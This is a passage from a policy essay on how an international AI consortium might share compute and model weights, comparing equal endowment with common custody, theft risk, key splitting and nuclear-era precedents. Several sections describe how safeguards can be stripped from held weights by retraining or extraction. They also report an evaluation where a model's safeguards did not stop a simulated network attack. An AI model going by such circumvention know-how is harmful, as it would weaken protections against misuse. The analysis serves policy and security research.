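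Members would also choose how quickly to hand work over to AI. A government that lets AI systems run companies, ministries and weapons with little human supervision can move faster than one that requires a person to approve each important decision. Identical models leave the pressure to delegate in place and may well increase it, because if every member has the same AI, using it more aggressively is one of the few ways left to get ahead.

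Military fears would make it harder for members to limit their growth. Robots and AI systems can switch from making cars to making drones much faster than human workers can retrain, so each member would have to treat a rival's economic growth as a possible threat. Democracies might find restraint especially difficult, since public debate and legal checks take time, and a rival without them would not have to wait. A limit on growth would also be harder to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors would have to look at the whole economy.

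The ninefold gap that Astral Codex Ten describes builds up because an economy growing by 150 percent a year gains a quarter every year on one growing by 100 percent. The gap depends heavily on how fast AI makes economies grow:

| Faster economy | Slower economy | Gap after 3 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% a year | 100% a year | 2.0 times | 9.3 times |
| 30% a year | 20% a year | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
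| 10% a year | 5% a year | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |

A smaller economy could also overtake a larger one by growing faster. If it started at half the size and grew by 150 percent a year while its rival grew by 100 percent, it would pass the rival in just over three years.

No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why AI might not produce such growth. AI could improve quickly at AI research but much more slowly at the broader range of tasks in the economy, and politics and regulation could delay its use. Both would slow the race to automate and give governments more time to agree on limits. But a 2.2-fold gap after ten years would still be enough to alarm a rival that had started level.

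### Ways to even out compute

Goldstein and Salib's equal split would directly address the number of copies each country could run. Based on Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, dividing American and Chinese compute equally would give each country 41 percent of the world total, and the United States would give up 43 percent of its chips. Private companies own most of those chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Washington would have to buy, rent or seize a large part of the companies' compute.

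Members would also have to repeat the split every year, since most compute is so new, and agree on how to measure compute. Counting arithmetic operations isn't enough, because running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Two members with equal raw compute could therefore run quite different numbers of agents if one had newer chips. Inspectors would also need to check that nobody was using the shared chips for training.

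Capping each member's compute would require transferring less property, and there are few enough suppliers to police. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Under Plan A, the United States and China would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers and would put inspectors in the factories. But members would have to decide where to set the cap. A freeze at present levels would make the sevenfold gap permanent, and an equal cap at China's level would leave about six in every seven American chips idle.

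A compromise would be to stop the largest owners from adding compute while the others caught up. If the United States added none and China's compute grew 2.5-fold each year, China would catch up in a little over two years. China couldn't make enough chips for this in its own factories, so the United States would have to let it buy them.

The third remedy is to put data centres on the territory of members that have few. Plan A would offer this to countries outside the two great powers, along with access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates, in return for following the rules. A host is in a stronger position than a remote customer, because it could seize the data centre if the owner cut it off. It would need reliable electricity and trained operators, and the centre would soon be obsolete without a steady supply of replacement chips. The owner might also insist on a way to switch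 the chips off remotely, which would take away much of the host's independence.

Smaller members could also pool their chips. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. Ten countries could therefore split the cost of training one model, but they would still need ten countries' worth of chips to run it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster used for it will cost $20.6 billion. The EU plans five data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Pooling could keep a group of middle-sized members within reach of the leaders' next model without anyone giving up compute. It would not give their citizens more compute for running models, and most of the chips would still be American designs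 that the US government could refuse to export.

A state with a lot of compute has an obvious reason not to share it, since it loses every chip it gives away. Abecassis and colleagues expect countries that control leading AI to have little incentive to spread it, because their security and much of their economy may depend on it. Under the Forethought draft treaty, the United States would have enough votes to block any release of the models. It could offer identical models as a concession and treat its chips as a separate matter.

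A government could justify such a refusal with the arguments already made against exporting American chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help its laboratories close the gap. An American government that accepted this reasoning would be very unlikely to hand over 43 percent of its compute without getting something in return.

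Current policy is less strict than that. Since January 2026 the United States has considered sales of chips up to the H200 case by case, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million of them to reach China. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million H200s would increase that total by roughly half. However, the United States would be paid for the chips and can stop the sales at any time.

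A compute-rich state might agree to more if it feared that a desperate rival would attack, or if it expected to lose its own lead. If the forum post's prediction about electricity came true, American governments might come to prefer an equal split to an open contest, and Chinese governments might lose interest in an equal split.

Satisfying small members would take much less compute than satisfying a main rival. Raising twenty of them to a tenth of a percent of the world's compute each would take at most 2 percentage points from the United States' 72% share. Each would then have about 17,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run more than 500 copies of the two-trillion-weight model.

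## What sharing would spread, and the case for common custody

Giving twenty small members enough chips to run the final models would also create twenty more places where thieves could steal the models. Opponents of an equal endowment think this risk outweighs any calming effect on the race. Nobody could recall the copies, every holder would have to guard its own, and any government with a copy could remove its safeguards. The main alternative is common custody, in which members use the models but none holds a complete copy of the weights.

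### What a government could do with its own copy

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users, fix safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model. An equal endowment would be milder, because member governments would take over these controls, but the consortium would lose them just as permanently. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in the model a year after the sunset, the consortium could ask its former members to stop using it but could not make them.

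A consortium that keeps custody can still hand over copies later, but it can't get them back once it has shared them. That favours waiting for as long as nobody is sure what the models can do.

A model's built-in safeguards would give little protection against its new owner. The US standards agency, NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however robust they are (NIST 2026).

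The Forethought draft treaty defines a model as secure only if nobody could realistically turn it into an unsafe one. By that standard, no model would be secure once a member held its weights. The draft also calls for rules that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A government with the weights could remove that restriction with a modest amount of further training, then use the model to read its citizens' messages or to run a security service that never refused an order.

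Large authoritarian states could probably build such systems without help. The endowment would make the most difference in countries that could not, including some whose governments might change. A country that received a model as a democracy would still have it after a coup.

Fearon's theory of preventive war supplies one of the best arguments for sharing. According to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI will not end the ability of nuclear powers to destroy one another, but could put weapons of mass destruction within many more people's reach. If he is right on both counts, giving every member the same models would do less for the great powers' safety than supporters hope, because nuclear deterrence would protect a power that had fallen behind. Spreading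 the models would still risk giving more people access to such weapons.

### How the risk of theft grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its copy to thieves, and that a theft from one holder makes a theft from another no more or less likely. The chance that all n holders keep their copies for a year is 0.97^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.97^n. For one holder this is 3 percent. For nine, the number of founding members in the Forethought draft, it is 24 percent, and for twenty-seven it is 56 percent. The risk also accumulates over time:

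| Holders | One year, 3% risk each | Five years, 3% a year each | Five years, 1% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 14% | 5% |
| 9 | 24% | 75% | 36% |
| 27 | 56% | 98% | 74% |

The 3 percent is invented, and the real figure might be much higher or lower. The assumption that thefts are independent is also unrealistic. Members with identical models would probably run them on similar software, so one undiscovered flaw could expose many copies at once. If all twenty-seven members were always robbed together, the yearly chance of a theft would be only 3 percent.

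Thieves would look for the weakest holder, because they need only one copy. If eight of the nine holders each had a 3 percent yearly risk of theft and the ninth had a 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 37 percent. Each member would also run the model in several data centres and let contractors work on it, so thieves would have more places to steal it from than there were members.

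An endowment would leave fewer states with a reason to steal the model, because members would already have it. If the United States and China were both members, two of the most capable attackers would have no reason to steal the original weights, though they would still spy on each other's improvements. Criminal groups and excluded states would have as much reason to steal as before, and more copies to target.

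### Whether anyone can guard weights against a state

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that RAND developed earlier for protecting model weights. The scale matches five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. Level 3 should stop ten experienced hackers with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled senior employee. Level 4 should stop a hundred specialists with a year and $10 million, an operation that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 should stop most operations that only the most capable states attempt, with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

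AI companies have been well short of level 5. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met level 3. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Companies don't publish this information, so both are outsiders' judgments. If they are still roughly right, a great power that badly wanted a company's weights could probably get them.

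A consortium could do better, since it would have governments' money and intelligence agencies behind it. MacAskill expects a monopoly on AGI to make weights easier to secure, but he also warns that more participating countries could make security harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centers that would run finished models at level 5, using one-way data links, strict separation between systems, and communication rules mathematically proved correct. Nobody has shown that the design would hold against a real attack. A consortium might build a few such data centers, but it is hard to imagine every member of a large one doing so.

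Know-how is harder still to protect because it can leak through a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing it, from bribery and planted job candidates to military seizure of the building. Amateurs could succeed with some, such as using an exposed password. The specialists the researchers consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation.

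Level 5 protection for know-how might require researchers to live on site and give up travel, and nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive topics. Under an equal endowment, every member would have to follow these rules. Preparing the facilities could take years. These findings rest on the opinions of a few dozen specialists at most. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought the strictest physical measures were essential, while some cybersecurity experts doubted they were worth the expense.

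### How soon outsiders would catch up anyway

The value of guarding the weights depends on how long outsiders would need to build something as good. If they could do it in six months, custody would delay them by six months.

Open-weight models trail the leaders by four to eight months, according to most recent estimates. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model from about seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

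The size of the gap also depends on the test. UK AISI found that another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, put it eight months behind overall. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the gap. It also warns that open models may not match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in spring 2026.

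All of these estimates come from a world of open competition, in which followers learn from the leaders. A consortium that enforced a worldwide ban would hold the followers back too. If it kept a five-year monopoly, anyone who stole its weights would gain five years of progress at once. A small member would make the same jump when it received the endowment, and so would its criminals if its security failed. An endowment would therefore be most dangerous if the consortium had worked well. If the ban had failed and outsiders were only six months behind, most of what the copies spread would soon have spread anyway.

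### Misuse in cyberattack and biology

UK AISI measures hacking ability with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes set Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to attack this network ten times. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

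The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access. It did much worse at turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 cases.

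These attacks are cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much less capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's code is public, so a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is before most users have received the update.

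A provider that keeps the weights can at least watch for this kind of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about thirty organisations, and it closed their accounts. If a government ran its own copy, nobody outside the country could monitor its use this way or cut off its access.

There is less public evidence on biology. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Those protections include software on Anthropic's servers that blocks dangerous conversations, and a copy running elsewhere would not have it. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, but a model that could do roughly all the intellectual work humans can would be a much better teacher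 than today's systems. Defence is also slower in biology than in software. A company can fix a software flaw within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

Wide access to models also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

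This disagreement matters for an endowment because, if defenders gain more from the final models than attackers do, giving every member copies would make them all safer, especially those with little expertise of their own. AI can now turn fixes into attacks quickly, which suggests that defenders gain only if they can repair their systems quickly.

### Splitting the key among members

MacAskill's Forethought plan for custody is meant to stop the United States from taking sole control of AGI. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the weights, give a part to each of the nine founding members, and require six of them (two thirds) to agree before anyone could unlock the model. He proposed this for the project itself, but members could keep the arrangement after the consortium ends.

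In practice, they could encrypt the whole file and divide only the key, which is a secret number. For example, they could divide the key among three members so that any two can unlock the model.

1. Suppose the key is 7. The members' software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The line crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key.
2. Each member gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
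3. Any two members can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A single member could draw lines through its point in every direction, so it learns nothing about the key.

With a threshold of six out of nine, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key. The members would have to generate the key jointly, because anyone who made it alone would know it.

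Splitting the key almost removes the risk of theft from storage. If thieves had a 3 percent chance each year of stealing each member's part, their chance of getting at least six of the nine in a year would be about one in 18 million. If each member instead held a complete copy at the same risk, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 24 percent.

But the members must unlock the model wherever it runs, because chips need the unencrypted weights in memory to answer a question. If it ran in four data centres, each with a 3 percent yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 11 percent, however carefully the members had divided the key. Common custody is therefore safer mainly because a few well-guarded data centres can serve everyone.

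Common custody would also distribute power differently from the rest of the draft treaty, which gives the eight founders other than the United States a combined 15 percent of the equity. Each founder would hold one part of the key, so any four could keep the model locked, and any six of the other eight could technically unlock it without American consent.

Half of the project's computing would be on American soil, and the key would give no protection if the United States seized those data centres while the model was running. MacAskill would guard against this with the shared kill switches, which would have to work before American engineers could copy the weights or disconnect the switches. The switches might also let one government stop everyone's AI over an unrelated quarrel, unless the treaty required several governments to act together.

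### Publishing the methods and guarding the weights

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would publish nearly all research but keep the weights locked away. It would use some data centres for research and training, and others only to run approved models for the public.

The research data centres would keep the weights and much of the training data in a sealed database that no human could read directly. All outgoing information would pass through a link limited to about one megabyte a second and be recorded in a public database. At that speed, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, even if thieves used the whole link. The weights would still have to travel to the data centres that serve the public, which would each need protection too.

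Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. This access might be worth more to a small country than the model files, since its scientists could study and help improve AI that the country could never afford to train.

How much protection this would give depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks. Suppose the AI Futures Project's rough guesses represent the share of the years of progress that outsiders receive. Suppose also that better algorithms keep tripling what the same chips can do each year, and that the consortium works for five years.

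| Arrangement | Share that leaks | How far behind outsiders' methods would be | Compute they would need to match the consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research public | 67% | 1.7 years | 6 times as much |
| Secure site, researchers can leave | 47% | 2.7 years | 18 times as much |
| Secure site, nobody leaves | 14% | 4.3 years | 113 times as much |
| Equal endowment, for members | 100% | None | The same amount |

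Even if most of the methods leaked, keeping the weights and datasets secret would seriously hinder a secret project with few chips. It would hinder a great power much less, since a great power might already have most of the chips it needed. Outsiders could also use the leaked methods to improve open-weight models that anyone can download, and governments could not recall those either. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep algorithms from the strongest states, so it prefers to limit how many new algorithms anybody develops.

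### Non-proliferation

Others take the stricter position that the most capable AI should stay in as few hands as possible. They expect the great powers to restrain one another through deterrence, and argue that even rivals share an interest in keeping such AI away from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and make AI companies screen for dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

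Belfield proposes a treaty on chips that resembles the one on nuclear weapons. States could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that they regulated AI properly. He points out that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three suppliers, while each of the items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Even so, he expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

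Chip controls are better at stopping people from training a model than from running one. Training a successor may take tens of thousands of chips, but the two-trillion-weight model in the earlier example runs on 32, which a criminal group could probably buy or rent under a false name. Once a copy had leaked, a treaty on chips would mainly limit how many copies the thieves could run.

A supporter of non-proliferation could still accept giving the final models to very few members. If only the United States and China received them, there would be two holders, and both could probably build something similar within a year or so. A twentieth copy, in a country with no AI industry and weak security, would add far more risk. But a consortium that gave copies to only two members would no longer be treating every member the same.

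### Letting defenders go first

Another way to reduce the damage is to give defenders access before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would not release the model generally, but gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

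Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, was 27 years old and let attackers crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

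Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so the aim was to gain time. Defenders might have four to seven months, judging by UK AISI's estimated lag. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the fix and users have to install it.

A consortium could apply the same idea when it ends. During its final year, hospitals, power companies and software makers in every member state could use the models through an interface, and members would receive their copies only afterwards. This would cost little and give every member some experience of running the models.

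A consortium would find it harder than Anthropic did to decide who counted as a defender. Anthropic chose mostly large American companies and organisations with an obvious interest in repairing their own software. A consortium would have to choose among governments whose cyber agencies look for flaws both to fix them and to use them against other states. If it gave every agency access on the same day, each would race to exploit flaws in the others' systems before the others could repair them.

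### What members would lose without their own copies

Supporters of an equal endowment can reply that common custody protects the weights by leaving members dependent on whoever controls the data centres. A member could use a kill switch to stop the model, but not to keep it running if the host cut that member off. Once a country's hospitals and tax offices depended on the model, its government would hurt itself by using the switch, and the host would know this. An army would be even less willing to rely on software that a foreign government could turn off.

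In the earlier example, a secret programme lost 5 on average under an equal endowment, because matching the consortium's models brought no gain. Under common custody, the same programme would have a 30 percent chance of giving the member a copy that nobody could switch off. If having that copy were worth at least 17 more to the member than shared use, the programme would be worth running. Members would therefore have a reason to cheat unless they valued shared use at about 83 percent or more of what their own copy would be worth.

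Shared use might satisfy a small country whose realistic alternative was to buy access from a foreign company. It would probably not satisfy a great power, which could afford the programme and would care most about military independence. This is a problem for custody, because the great powers are the members a consortium most needs to keep from racing.

Exclusion could also push states outside the consortium to race. MacAskill sees this as a source of bargaining power for America's allies, which could threaten to build a rival programme that cut corners on safety, or to sell model weights to China. He adds that some countries might even threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war if the United States pursued AGI alone. States shut out of a consortium's models would have similar options. A government that feared losing all its power might not settle for the cheap access and share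 of the profits that Forethought's plan offers.

Concentrating the models is also dangerous. The AI Futures Project argues that if a few companies or one government controlled the best AI, this could lead to a dictatorship, and that this would be less likely if many countries had similarly powerful AI. For example, citizens whose government used AI for propaganda might be able to consult a foreign model. Under common custody, someone who captured the data centres and their switches would control everyone's AI. Splitting the key makes that harder, but the members would be relying on security that no AI company has yet achieved.

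Custody may also stop protecting the model once someone learns to imitate it. The list of 44 methods by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out what is inside it or to train a substitute. Members would need generous access for custody to be worth much to them, but that access would make extraction easier. A substitute would probably be worse than the original, but its owner could remove any safeguards it had inherited.

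The members could compromise by sharing each model's weights once defenders had used it for a year and keeping newer models in common custody. Every member would then have a model that nobody else could switch off, and anyone who stole a member's copy would gain only abilities the world had had time to prepare for. But if AI were still improving quickly, a year-old model would offer little protection against a rival with a newer one, and a member that feared losing access to the newest models would still have a reason to build its own.

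## Whether members would believe the promise, and what past joint projects show

A member that expects to own a full copy of the models one day has less reason to build its own, but the expectation has to be strong. In the earlier example of a secret programme, a member did better by cheating unless it was at least 80 percent sure of receiving the models. The government that made the promise would have to keep it years later, probably under different leaders, when it had the most to lose by doing so.

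### How a government could break its word

The state hosting the data centres could seize them, so Forethought's plan includes kill switches and split weights. The host would be most tempted just before the sunset, when the models were most capable and it was about to lose its special position.

A quieter way to break the promise would be to hand over the second-best model. This is why Goldstein and Salib distrust a bare promise to share. A planned end date makes the problem worse, because a member that discovered the deception a year after that date would have no consortium to complain to.

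A legislature could forbid the transfer even if the president or prime minister wanted to make it. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so engineers in an American data centre would have to obey the newer law even if that broke the treaty.

Members could also cancel the promise legally. The Forethought draft allows treaty amendments by two thirds of the votes if two thirds of the founders agree, and the nine founders would hold 67 percent of the equity. If the treaty promised copies to thirty members, the founders could delete that clause by themselves.

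A state could also leave the treaty before the sunset. Many arms treaties let a party withdraw after "extraordinary events", and each party largely judges for itself what counts. Finke points out that the general law of treaties also allows withdrawal, in narrow circumstances, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke gives the example of an outside state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. A host that wanted to keep AGI for itself could easily claim that this had happened.

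If a seizure, a substitution and a legislative ban each had an independent 10 percent chance, members could be only 73 percent sure of receiving the real models. That is below the 80 percent at which the secret programme stopped being worthwhile.

### What happened to Britain's share of the bomb

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a well-documented case of a government breaking a promise to share a decisive technology. In 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that British officials thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Americans had overtaken them, and the minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

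The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 let British scientists into the Manhattan Project. Its terms appear in a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Scientists working on the same problems would fully exchange research, but the two countries would decide case by case what to share about building and running large plants. Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

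Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the Hyde Park agreement. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document, which a trusted officer had flown over. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the code name for the bomb project, referred to something about naval guns.

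In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what it meant. Attlee wanted help with the reactors Britain was planning. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant designs for plutonium plants. American negotiators also worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, where it might disrupt talks on international control.

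In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear information even with close allies and allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

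Historians' evidence suggests that continued sharing would probably not have prevented the British bomb. Britain made contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, and ministers approved a plant that December, eight months before the McMahon Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, reports that nobody challenged Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, when he told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs.

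A later American offer is even stronger evidence. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison, 1992) reports, from a British document, that in early 1949 General Eisenhower proposed that Britain abandon its atomic programme in exchange for finished bombs. Britain refused. John Kent, the historian who found the document, thinks the British government was determined to have its own bomb with or without American approval, because accepting would have shown that it depended on the United States. Another historian, John Simpson, doubts that Eisenhower could have kept his word, since Congress had forbidden cooperation.

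But better sharing might have weakened one of the British ministers' reasons for building a bomb. They took their decision more than two years before NATO existed, and Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, concluded that Britain had to make its own bomb if it wanted to be sure of having a nuclear deterrent. TIME's *Bombs for Britain* also describes a British proposal to suspend making bombs for at least three years if the Americans shared all their atomic information and stored some bombs in Britain. Sharing might therefore have made the British programme smaller or slower, even if it didn't prevent it.

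For an AI consortium, the main lesson of this history is about the form of the promise. Two leaders made the earlier promise in private, in words their successors could read narrowly. A published and ratified treaty that listed exactly what each member would receive would be harder to forget or reinterpret, though it would still not bind a later Congress.

The case is weaker evidence of whether an equal endowment would work if members received it. The British wanted a weapon that no foreign government could withhold, and an endowment would give each member its own copy of the models. Eisenhower's bombs would also have run out eventually, whereas the know-how in an endowment would let a member build more models.

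Britain eventually recovered part of what it had lost because it had uranium ore the Americans needed. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new ore equally. The British stockpile soon far exceeded current needs, while the American programme was short. In January 1948 a new arrangement gave the United States most of the ore and Britain exchanges of information in nine areas, although Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. An AI consortium has members with similar leverage, such as the Netherlands, which makes machines that the chip industry can't do without. These members would have to keep some of it until the transfer was complete.

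### Spreading the plants so that a seizure gains little

While Congress was debating the McMahon Act, a board of American scientists and businessmen proposed the opposite approach, now called the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946; reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*) recommended giving an international authority exclusive control of every dangerous activity, including uranium mining, the production of bomb material and research on explosives. Countries could carry out safer work, such as most research and some kinds of power reactor, under licence.

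The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would recognise this as a sign that it was preparing for war and would have comparable plants with which to respond.

The plan reduced what the host could gain from a seizure, so it didn't depend on trusting the host. The Forethought plan does this only partly. If the United States seized its half of the project's data centres, the other eight founders would have about 6 percent each. If all nine founders had equal shares, any one of them could seize only 11 percent, and the others would hold the remaining 89 percent. But equal shares would balance only the consortium's own compute. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so members would have to count its private data centres too.

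Seizing a plant also gives more warning than copying a model. A country that took over a uranium plant would need time to turn the output into bombs, and the others could use that time to respond. A host could copy the weights overnight without anyone noticing. If every host already had the same weights, however, copying them would give no advantage in model quality, and the contest would again depend on compute.

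Barnard and colleagues also had to persuade the United States to give up its monopoly. They proposed that it do so in stages that the treaty would fix in advance. American plants would keep operating on American soil through the transition, so the United States would still be in a strong position if the plan collapsed. Negotiators would receive some theoretical information first, the authority would receive practical know-how for each activity as it took over that activity, and research on weapons would come last. The board accepted that the early disclosures might help a country acting in bad faith build a bomb perhaps a year or so sooner.

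Bernard Baruch presented his own version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, under which the United States would scrap its bombs only after the authority was working. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the plan never took effect. Brown attributes the rejection to a variety of reasons. One was presumably the order of events, since the Soviets would have had to open their country to an international authority while only the Americans had bombs. Because nobody tried the plan, it is evidence only that its designers thought dispersal could make a seizure unattractive. Its failure is a warning about transferring models and know-how at the end of a consortium, because the other members would have to trust the strongest one first.

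### Equal rights for unequal payments

The rivals building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, agreed to share knowledge equally although they pay different amounts. The seven members are the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and they signed the agreement in 2006. Europe pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each.

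Under the ITER agreement, members have votes in proportion to their contributions, which also influence how staff posts are distributed. But members share the scientific benefits equally. The organisation must license any intellectual property it creates to every member for fusion research, on the same terms, free of charge and irrevocably. These licences continue after a member withdraws and after the agreement ends. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database in which members declare what they have produced, and a yearly meeting of specialists to discuss the records.

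Two other clauses would suit an AI consortium. Any member except the host, Euratom, may withdraw after ten years. Amendments need the agreement of every member, so a majority could not take away a member's rights.

The agreement runs for 35 years. At least six years before it expires, the council must either vote unanimously to extend it by up to ten years or plan its closure. Members therefore can't be surprised by a sudden ending, but in an AI consortium the same notice would also give them six years to prepare for a race.

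ITER members also run their own fusion programmes. China and South Korea, for instance, have their own experimental reactors, and the agreement encourages national laboratories to use ITER's results. This works partly because a lead in fusion research would not let one member disarm another. Under an exclusive AI consortium, members' own AI programmes would be illegal until the sunset. ITER is therefore good evidence that states will accept equal knowledge for unequal payments, but the evidence is weak for a technology that could decide a war.

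Even ITER's rules make an exception for the most valuable kind of knowledge. When a member supplies a part that relies on its companies' existing trade secrets, it must let the organisation use those secrets to run and repair the reactor. But it need only make its best efforts to let other members buy the parts or a licence for the secrets. An AI consortium that copied this clause could give every member the weights while the leading companies kept the training methods they had brought with them.

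Another, broader exception lets a member withhold technology if transferring it would break its own export-control laws. A government that wanted to avoid sharing could pass a law forbidding the transfer.

China already has export controls that cover some AI. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendations, to the list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI technology, AsiaOne reported.

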